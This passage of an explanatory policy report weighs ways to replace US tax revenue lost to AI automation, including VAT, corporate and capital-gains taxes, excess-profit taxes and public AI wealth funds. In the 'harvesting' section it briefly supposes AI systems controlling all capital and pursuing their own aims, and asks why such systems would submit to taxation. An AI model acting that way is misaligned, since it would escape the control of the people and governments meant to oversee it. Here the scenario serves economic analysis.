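Lee Lockwood, a University of Virginia economist who works with Anton Korinek, applies this to AI. In a New York Times column excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI*, Peter Coy illustrates the view by saying the government should tax a person who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter, but not a business that uses it for an advertising campaign. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt business use. The exemption makes economic sense but leaves little to tax. If consumers account for a fifth of AI sales, the 3 percent tax raises about $0.8 billion net instead of $4 billion. Politicians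 tend to want the reverse. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a token tax on large-scale corporate use that would exempt consumers.

The $8 of waste assumes that the displaced worker finds something equally productive to do. If about a quarter of the $108 is tax, she keeps $81. Suppose she can't find another job and values her free time at $81. The company then uses $100 of resources to free up time worth $81, only because it has to pay tax on her labor. Acemoglu and colleagues see a case for taxing automation for roughly this reason, when the government taxes labor heavily and can't correct the imbalance directly. Cutting the tax on labor is usually the better remedy, but a government short of revenue can't easily afford it.

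### When a small tax on robots can help

Economists have found a further exception to the Diamond and Mirrlees result when automation lowers some workers' pay and the tax system can't target help to them. A tax on robots then supports their wages indirectly by slowing the automation that competes with them.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that the government should tax robots while some routine workers are too far into their careers to switch occupations, and stop once those workers have retired, because younger people can choose other occupations. On this view a robot tax is temporary, so it can't permanently replace revenue from wages.

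Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula that calculates the best tax rate from measurable quantities, mainly how much robots change wages at different points in the income distribution. Using US evidence, they get a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's price. They also find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, likewise finds that a small tax would be best for the US, and that its benefits would be small and become negligible as robots get cheaper. In his model, the best policy can be a subsidy, depending on which workers gain and lose.

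These rates are close to the 3 percent in the Casar bill, but the economists chose them to reduce inequality and had no revenue target. They also modeled industrial robots, which mostly replace workers on low and middle pay. If AI mainly displaces lawyers, analysts and software developers, as RAND expects, a tax on it would support the pay of people who already earn more than average. That would weaken the inequality argument for the tax, and might reverse it, unless the profits from AI went to people who were richer still. If AI mainly replaces clerks and call-center staff, the results for robots apply fairly directly.

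### Should taxes slow automation down?

Simon Johnson and Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology makes most people better off only if it makes workers more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Irwin and colleagues cite Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly while wages stagnated and living conditions got worse. On that reading, workers may eventually find new jobs, but this can take 40 years. Johnson prefers a more modest policy than a heavy tax on AI. In a 2023 memo with Acemoglu and David Autor, he recommended taxing companies at the same rate whether they hire people or buy equipment and algorithms. That would discourage automation that is profitable only because of the tax code, without discouraging other automation.

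ITIF replies that a compute tax would slow the productivity growth that raises living standards in the long run, and would hurt small companies most. It estimates that at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation and expects growth to create others. That estimate is not far below RAND's 10 to 15 percent of hours over 15 years, so the two mainly disagree about what happens to the affected workers afterward. ITIF also argues that the tax would move AI development to other countries without slowing it worldwide. This is a strong objection to taxing chips or calculations in the US, but a much weaker one to taxing what American customers buy.

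*A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues against taxing AI either to slow it down or to create a new tax base. It argues that a tax suits cigarettes because society wants less smoking, but AI also produces medical advances and translations that society wants more of. An across-the-board tax would fall on those uses as well as the ones that replace workers. Its argument against creating a new tax base is that nobody knows enough about a future with little human labor to rewrite the tax code for it now. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, makes a similar argument and warns against policies designed for outlandish scenarios.

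The first reply is persuasive about high tax rates, but a 3 percent tax would reduce AI use by only a few percent, less than a few months of falling prices might add. The second is right about uncertainty, but waiting also has a drawback, since Congress is slow and even the Casar bill's tax would start only a year after the bill became law. Irwin and colleagues suggest writing the tax in advance and applying it only once AI produces exceptional growth. That would preserve the flexibility Reason Foundation wants, provided that the law's definition of a token still describes how companies sell AI by then.

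## Raising more from capital, consumption or public ownership

Broad taxes could cover the $160 billion loss in the worked example at fairly ordinary rates. A value added tax (VAT) of about 2.5 percent would raise enough, as would increasing the corporate tax rate from 21 to about 29 percent. A public investment fund could supply the money without a new annual tax, but it would need to hold about $3.2 trillion of shares.

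| Option | What would raise about $160 billion a year | If income moves from workers to owners | When the money arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | A rate of 2.5% | Yield falls slightly | Soon after the tax starts | Owners save much of their income |
| Higher corporate tax | A rate of 29% | Yield rises if companies report the profit | Quarterly, but later from companies with large deductions | Deductions, foreign subsidiaries, cheap AI |
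| Higher tax on gains from sales | Perhaps no rate | Yield rises | When owners sell | Owners stop selling |
| Yearly tax on gains | 23.8% of $670 billion in gains | Yield rises with share prices | Every year | Falling markets |
| Excess-profit tax | An extra 20% of $800 billion in excess profit | Yield rises if a few companies dominate | When profits do | Telling excess profit from a reward for risk |
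| Public fund | $3.2 trillion of shares, paying out 5% a year | Yield rises with share prices | Once the fund owns the shares | Falling markets, political control |

*Rough calculations at 2026 levels, not official estimates. They leave out most changes in behavior.*

### The first stage: taxing what people buy

The most developed theory of what should replace taxes on wages comes from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They ask what a government should tax if machines can do essentially all economically valuable work, and they divide the change into two stages. In the first, people earn less and less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use up a growing share of output themselves. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Korinek and Lockwood say the company had no input into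 their analysis.)

They first show that there is a limit to what labor taxes can raise. At the tax rate that brings in the most money, the government collects:

Maximum labor tax revenue, as a share of GDP = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 44 percent of GDP at a labor share of 57 percent, and it approaches zero as the labor share does. But the US collects only about 11.4 percent of GDP from labor, and the limit would not fall that low until the labor share reached 12 percent, so it hardly matters for a ten-year projection. If the labor share fell to 52 percent, Congress could keep labor taxes at 11.4 percent of GDP by collecting 22 cents per dollar of labor income instead of 20, but the people losing income would pay the higher rate.

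Korinek and Lockwood's preferred replacement is a consumption tax. They prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both (0.25 ÷ 1.25). If one person earns $100,000 and another sells $100,000 of shares, and each spends all of it, each gets $80,000 of goods and pays $20,000 in tax, whereas a wage tax would apply only to the first person.

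When wages fall, workers spend less, but owners of capital spend part of what they gain, and a VAT taxes that spending. Total consumption would probably still fall somewhat, because owners tend to save more than workers do. Suppose workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar they lose and owners spend 50 cents of each dollar they gain. If $1.6 trillion moves from workers to owners, consumption falls by $640 billion, or about 3 percent, while payroll tax revenue falls by about 9 percent.

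Owners still owe tax on the other 50 cents when they spend it. If they first invest the money and it doubles, the tax doubles too. But a ten-year projection doesn't include tax on spending in year 20, and the government may never collect the tax if owners keep reinvesting or spend the money abroad.

#### Why not tax the return on savings?

Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing normal returns in the first stage, because such a tax penalizes people for waiting to spend. Someone who saves $100 at 5 percent a year has $432 after 30 years. A 20 percent tax on each year's return leaves her with $324, a quarter less. Someone who spends the money after one year loses about 1 percent. A consumption tax takes the same fraction no matter when people spend.

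Korinek and Lockwood's proof that everyone could be better off without the tax on returns depends on strong assumptions, including that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability never changes. They also accept that evasion and administrative costs limit how high consumption taxes can go in practice. They find that once a government reaches that limit, some tax on normal returns is worthwhile if wealth is unequal enough.

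The same reasoning explains why they would tax AI services sold to consumers but not AI used in production. For example, a household would pay tax on a robot cleaning service, but a factory would pay none on its robots. A VAT makes this distinction automatically. A law firm that pays $250 of VAT on its AI software subtracts that amount from the VAT it collects from clients, and the tax ends up in the price the final customer pays. A general VAT therefore avoids the main revenue problem with a consumer-only token tax, which is that it would miss the value AI adds inside businesses.

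### What a VAT would take

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes, including state and local ones, would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. Covering the loss in the worked example would take a much lower rate. Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, or $21 trillion. If exemptions and evasion leave two-fifths of that in the tax base, each percentage point of VAT raises $85 billion. Official estimators subtract a little under a quarter of that because a VAT reduces income and payroll tax receipts, which leaves about $65 billion. A 2.5 percent VAT would therefore raise about $160 billion.

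If the government refunded the VAT on each person's first $10,000 of taxed spending to protect people on low incomes, it would need roughly double the rate, about 5 percent, to raise the same net amount. Dynan and colleagues suggest an exclusion of this kind so that the tax falls mainly on people with a lot of capital. They also argue that if Congress acts only after AI has made some owners extraordinarily rich, a consumption tax can still reach most of that wealth, because the owners won't have spent it yet. Another way to protect people on low incomes is to tax each household's income minus its net savings, at rates that rise with that amount.

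Muresianu favors a VAT whether or not AI changes the economy much. He considers consumption taxes more stable than income taxes and less harmful to growth. But he would use part of the revenue to replace income tax, and that part would not make up for lost payroll tax.

A VAT also loses less revenue than a tax on profit when AI is cheap. In the earlier accounting example, competition cut the price of a job from $1,000 to $260 and nearly eliminated the firm's profit. Customers then had $740 to spend on other things, and a VAT would apply to much of that spending. VAT revenue would fall only if total spending fell.

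Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that governments will probably tax consumption more but doubts this is much of an innovation. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and because Americans can deduct many kinds of saving, their income tax already works somewhat like a tax on consumption. If AI makes the economy much larger, he expects modest rates to be enough. In their final version, Korinek and Lockwood thank him for the point and say existing tax systems may be fairly well prepared.

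Korinek and Lockwood's model returns the revenue as equal payments to everyone. Weinzierl, who worries more about the workers, suspects that a large universal payment would do too little to help societies adjust. He suggests subsidizing work instead, including work that has personal meaning but earns nothing today. Under either policy, some of the new consumption tax would pay for new spending, so a forecaster can't treat all of it as a replacement for lost revenue.

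### The second stage: harvesting

A consumption tax stops raising revenue if nobody consumes the output. That could happen if the AI industry's few owners already have all they want and reinvest nearly everything it earns, or if AI systems come to control the capital and pursue their own aims. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which one AI entity owns all the capital and people live on the tax it pays.

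Each year, capital K turns into A × K, which includes whatever remains of the capital itself. The entity spends d × K on its own aims. The government takes a share τ of the rest for people to consume, and the entity reinvests what is left:

People's consumption = τ × (A − d) × K

Next year's capital = (1 − τ) × (A − d) × K

The government's problem resembles deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. Taking more now leaves less to grow. If people value consumption next year at β times the same consumption today, the best tax rate in the simplest version is:

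τ = 1 − β

The rate is 4 percent when β is 0.96, which means people discount the future by about 4 percent a year. More patient societies would choose a lower rate. The growth rate doesn't matter in this version because its two effects cancel out. Faster growth makes it more rewarding to leave capital invested, but it also means people will be richer later and would like to consume some of that wealth now.

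The two effects cancel only under one assumption about how willing people are to shift consumption over time, a quantity economists write as σ. The general formula is:

τ = 1 − β^σ × (γA)^(σ − 1)

γ is the AI entity's patience, and γA is what each dollar of capital becomes after the entity's spending but before tax. In the simple version, σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, which Korinek and Lockwood treat as a standard value, and capital grows 20 percent a year before tax, the best tax rate is about 11 percent.

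These rates apply to the whole stock of capital, not just the year's profit, so they take a larger share of that profit than they might suggest. If $100 of capital grows to $120, a 4 percent tax takes $4.80, or 24 percent of the gain. An 11 percent tax takes $13.20, or 66 percent of the gain. The higher rate gives people more at first, but after 14 years the lower rate brings in more each year because the capital has grown much faster under it.

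Weinzierl is skeptical of this stage. If people still control the AI systems, he sees nothing radical about taxing capital, since nearly every country already does. He thinks such taxes also help persuade the public that the economic system is legitimate. Standard models leave out this benefit, which he thinks could outweigh some lost growth. If people don't control the systems, he asks why the systems would let anyone tax them. That question is hard to answer within the model, because it assumes the AI entity owns everything but pays whatever tax the government sets.

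For a projection to 2036, the harvesting model is useful mainly as a warning about deductions. Korinek and Lockwood point out that corporate tax could be the starting point for a harvesting tax, but today's version largely exempts normal returns on investment. A company that reinvested everything could therefore grow for years while paying little tax, which a harvesting tax is meant to prevent.

### Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

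OpenAI would raise taxes on capital much sooner than Korinek and Lockwood would. In an April 2026 policy paper, it warned that AI could erode the tax base for programs such as Social Security. It suggested relying more on corporate income tax, capital gains tax "at the top" and measures aimed at "sustained AI-driven returns", according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). It also suggested exploring taxes on automated labor. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI has no taxable profit, so a higher corporate tax rate would cost it nothing at first, though its later tax bills could be large.

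The corporate tax rate is the simplest to change. Each percentage point yields about $19 billion at 2026 receipts, so raising $160 billion would take a little more than eight points. That would bring the rate to about 29 percent, still below the 35 percent rate in force before the 2017 tax law. A slightly smaller increase would be enough if the shift from wages also increased taxable profits. Dynan and colleagues caution that higher taxes on capital reduce saving, investment and growth, and that companies can move capital abroad unless other countries raise their taxes too.

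*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes a range of further options but doesn't recommend a single approach. It was written for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favors more progressive taxes. The options include bills meant to keep companies from moving profits to tax havens, which would tax foreign profits more heavily when the foreign government taxes them too little.

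#### Gains on shares

One option is to tax capital gains and dividends at the same rates as wages. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wants something similar, but he would use the money to exempt people earning less than $100,000 from federal income tax, according to Fortune (2026). His plan would therefore change who pays without making up for lost payroll tax.

The revenue from a higher tax rate on capital gains is uncertain because owners choose when to sell. Raising the top rate on gains and dividends from 23.8 to 40.8 percent, to match wages, would add at most about $190 billion to the $271 billion that these taxes raised in 2025, if nobody changed their behavior. If taxable gains and dividends fell by 42 percent, the increase would raise no additional revenue. Owners can avoid the higher rate by holding their shares until they die, so taxable gains are likely to fall substantially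 unless Congress also changes the rules for inherited assets.

Taxing gains at death would remove most of that incentive, but it would bring in money slowly, since a 40-year-old founder may live for another 45 years. A projection for the next decade should mainly include tax on the extra sales by people who no longer benefit from waiting, plus tax from the estates of older shareholders.

A yearly tax on gains would bring in money sooner. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would tax billionaires each year on the rise in value of their publicly traded shares. Owners of hard-to-value assets would pay when they sell, plus an extra charge to cancel the benefit of the delay. The yearly tax would reach AI founders who never sell their shares, but it would make revenue depend on the stock market. Suppose the people who owe the tax own $6 trillion of shares. If prices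 rise 10 percent, a 23.8 percent tax raises $143 billion. If prices then fall 10 percent, the government collects nothing and owes refunds or future credits worth $157 billion.

A federal wealth tax would not require measuring gains, but Dynan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Constitution allows one. They also cite the law professor Zachary Liscow, who argues for simpler changes because current taxes already apply to about 60 percent of the inflation-adjusted economic income of the richest 0.1 percent. He would raise the top income tax and corporate tax rates and end the exemption for gains at death.

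#### Write-offs and interest

Wamhoff and colleagues would also consider ending the immediate write-off for equipment. They compare a company that deducts the full cost of a $500,000 machine at once with one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years and deducts the pay over the same period. Like Michel, Muresianu answers that companies already deduct pay in full. He adds that they must still spread out deductions for many long-lived investments.

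The comparison leaves out when the companies pay. An employer deducts wages as it pays them, and a company that buys the machine with cash likewise deducts the price when it pays. The advantage appears when the company borrows, because it deducts the full price before repaying the loan and also deducts the interest. Wamhoff and colleagues recommend sharply limiting interest deductions, and they note that many supporters of write-offs share the concern. Congress could therefore reduce the subsidy for borrowing without settling the larger debate over write-offs.

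### Taxing excess profit

Taxing only excess profit appeals to economists who otherwise disagree about capital taxes, because a company would still make the investment despite the tax. If investors need a 10 percent return and a company earns $30 billion on $100 billion of capital, $10 billion is the normal return and $20 billion is excess profit. A 50 percent tax on the excess raises $10 billion and leaves the company a 20 percent return. Muresianu would design the corporate tax to exempt normal returns and reach excess profit, as would Korinek and Lockwood.

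If half of the $1.6 trillion that moves to owners in the worked example were excess profit, an extra 20 percent tax on it would replace the whole $160 billion. The actual share may be smaller, because the half that Dynan and colleagues assume also includes income from existing assets. Land, radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots and datasets that nobody can reproduce could also produce excess profit. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on these assets to become more valuable as the labor share falls.

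Governments have trouble identifying excess profit because the profit from a successful gamble looks the same. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of five AI developers. Four fail and one pays back $60 billion, so the investors make $10 billion on $50 billion, a normal return if it took two years. A 50 percent tax on the winner's $50 billion profit takes $25 billion and leaves the investors with an overall loss. To avoid discouraging investment in the next five developers, the government would have to refund half of the $40 billion lost on the other four, which cuts its revenue to $5 billion. A forecaster who looks only at the winner would expect five times as much.

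A tax on what OpenAI calls "sustained AI-driven returns" might reduce this problem if a single good year did not count as "sustained". But a tax on AI profits alone would still give companies a reason to report those profits as coming from other parts of the business, so a tax on all excess profit is safer. If competition pushes the price of AI down to the cost of providing it, neither tax would raise much.

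### How a public fund replaces tax revenue

A public fund owns shares and uses the income from them to pay for things that taxes would otherwise cover. Dynan and colleagues point out that the corporate tax already gives the government something like an ownership stake in companies. Companies would find it harder to avoid paying the government if it held actual shares, because the schemes that reduce their tax bills leave more for shareholders. A later Congress would also find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate.

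Some states have had such funds for generations. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests the state's oil money and has paid residents dividends for decades, but the payments vary widely. According to the findings section of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each resident received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A household can adjust to a smaller dividend, but a program with fixed commitments needs reserves. Texas's fund replaces taxes more directly, providing nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year.

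#### Senator Sanders's bill

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would create a federal fund quickly by taking shares instead of buying them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill as S. 4825 on June 18, 2026, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as in committee. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

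The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later sold a share to investors or gave one to an employee, it would have to issue another to the fund.

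*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill to create a fund with an expected value of $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. That is about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American, and more than twice the tax loss in the worked example. But the bill reserves the money for direct payments to the public and for needs such as health care, education and housing. The money would replace lost taxes only where Congress used it for programs the government already pays for.

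The fund might also lack the cash for its payouts. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their profits. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year and would have to sell shares to raise the other $280 billion. A 25 percent fall in AI shares would reduce the permitted payout by almost $90 billion. The Treasury would also lose the tax that private owners would have paid on the fund's shares.

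The fund's control over companies also makes its revenue harder to project. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards. Its goals include worker welfare, public safety and environmental sustainability, which the representatives could pursue even against a company's financial interest. American Action Forum objects that putting government representatives on boards would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. Supporters may think a say over AI is worth lower profits, but a forecaster should not assume the fund would earn what private shareholders earn today.

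#### Slower ways to build a fund

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper doesn't specify who would finance the fund. OpenAI has also proposed donating 1 to 5 percent of its shares, a plan it discussed with White House officials for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would support about $2.5 billion of spending a year. Futurism criticizes the plan for tying public welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, a risk that holding other businesses would reduce but not remove.

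The government could also borrow to buy shares. If it borrowed $3.2 trillion at 3.5 percent, it could pay out $160 billion a year from the shares but would owe $112 billion in interest, leaving $48 billion. It would need almost $11 trillion of shares to have $160 billion left after interest. Dynan and colleagues call this a leveraged bet and warn that counting expected share returns in the budget without adjusting for risk would make the outlook seem better than it is.

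### Options that work whether or not the labor share falls

A low-rate VAT comes closest. It would raise about $164 billion a year if the labor share stayed at 57 percent and about $159 billion if the share fell five points as described above. Even if AI had no effect on the labor share, the revenue would reduce a deficit that is already about 6 percent of GDP. A VAT has support both from Muresianu, who expects the labor share to hold up, and from Korinek and Lockwood, who plan for its collapse. Its main drawbacks are the burden on low-income households, which a refund can offset, and the work of setting up a tax the US has never had.

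Ending the exemption for gains at death and limiting interest deductions would also be reasonable in either case. Both would raise some money now and more if income moved to owners, and neither requires Congress to define AI. But together they couldn't raise all the revenue needed in the first ten years. An excess-profit tax with proper refunds for losses would do little harm if AI profits turned out to be ordinary, but would also raise little, so it makes more sense as a supplement. A higher corporate rate combined with the current write-offs falls in between, because it mostly taxes excess profit but depends on companies reporting that profit in the US.

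The larger measures depend much more on accurate forecasts about AI. If AI disappointed investors, Sanders's fund would own half of a shrunken industry, and new developers would have found it harder to raise money. If Congress adopted a harvesting tax while companies still needed workers, the tax would discourage investment that raises wages.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest public purchases of shares, or passing a law that begins them automatically if capital's share of income rises above a set level. The law would have to specify which measure of income it uses. According to Muresianu, labor's share of net income has stayed near 70 percent since 1940, so if the law used net income, the purchases might never begin, even as depreciation grew and the wage tax base shrank. Wages as a share of GDP, measured after the annual revision, would follow the tax base more closely.

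Congress could also start with a small VAT and raise the rate if the revenue shortfall grows. Korinek and Lockwood recommend strengthening consumption taxes before governments need them. Much of the work of a VAT is registering businesses and checking their refunds. Once that system exists, Congress can raise the rate from 2.5 to 5 percent with an ordinary tax bill.
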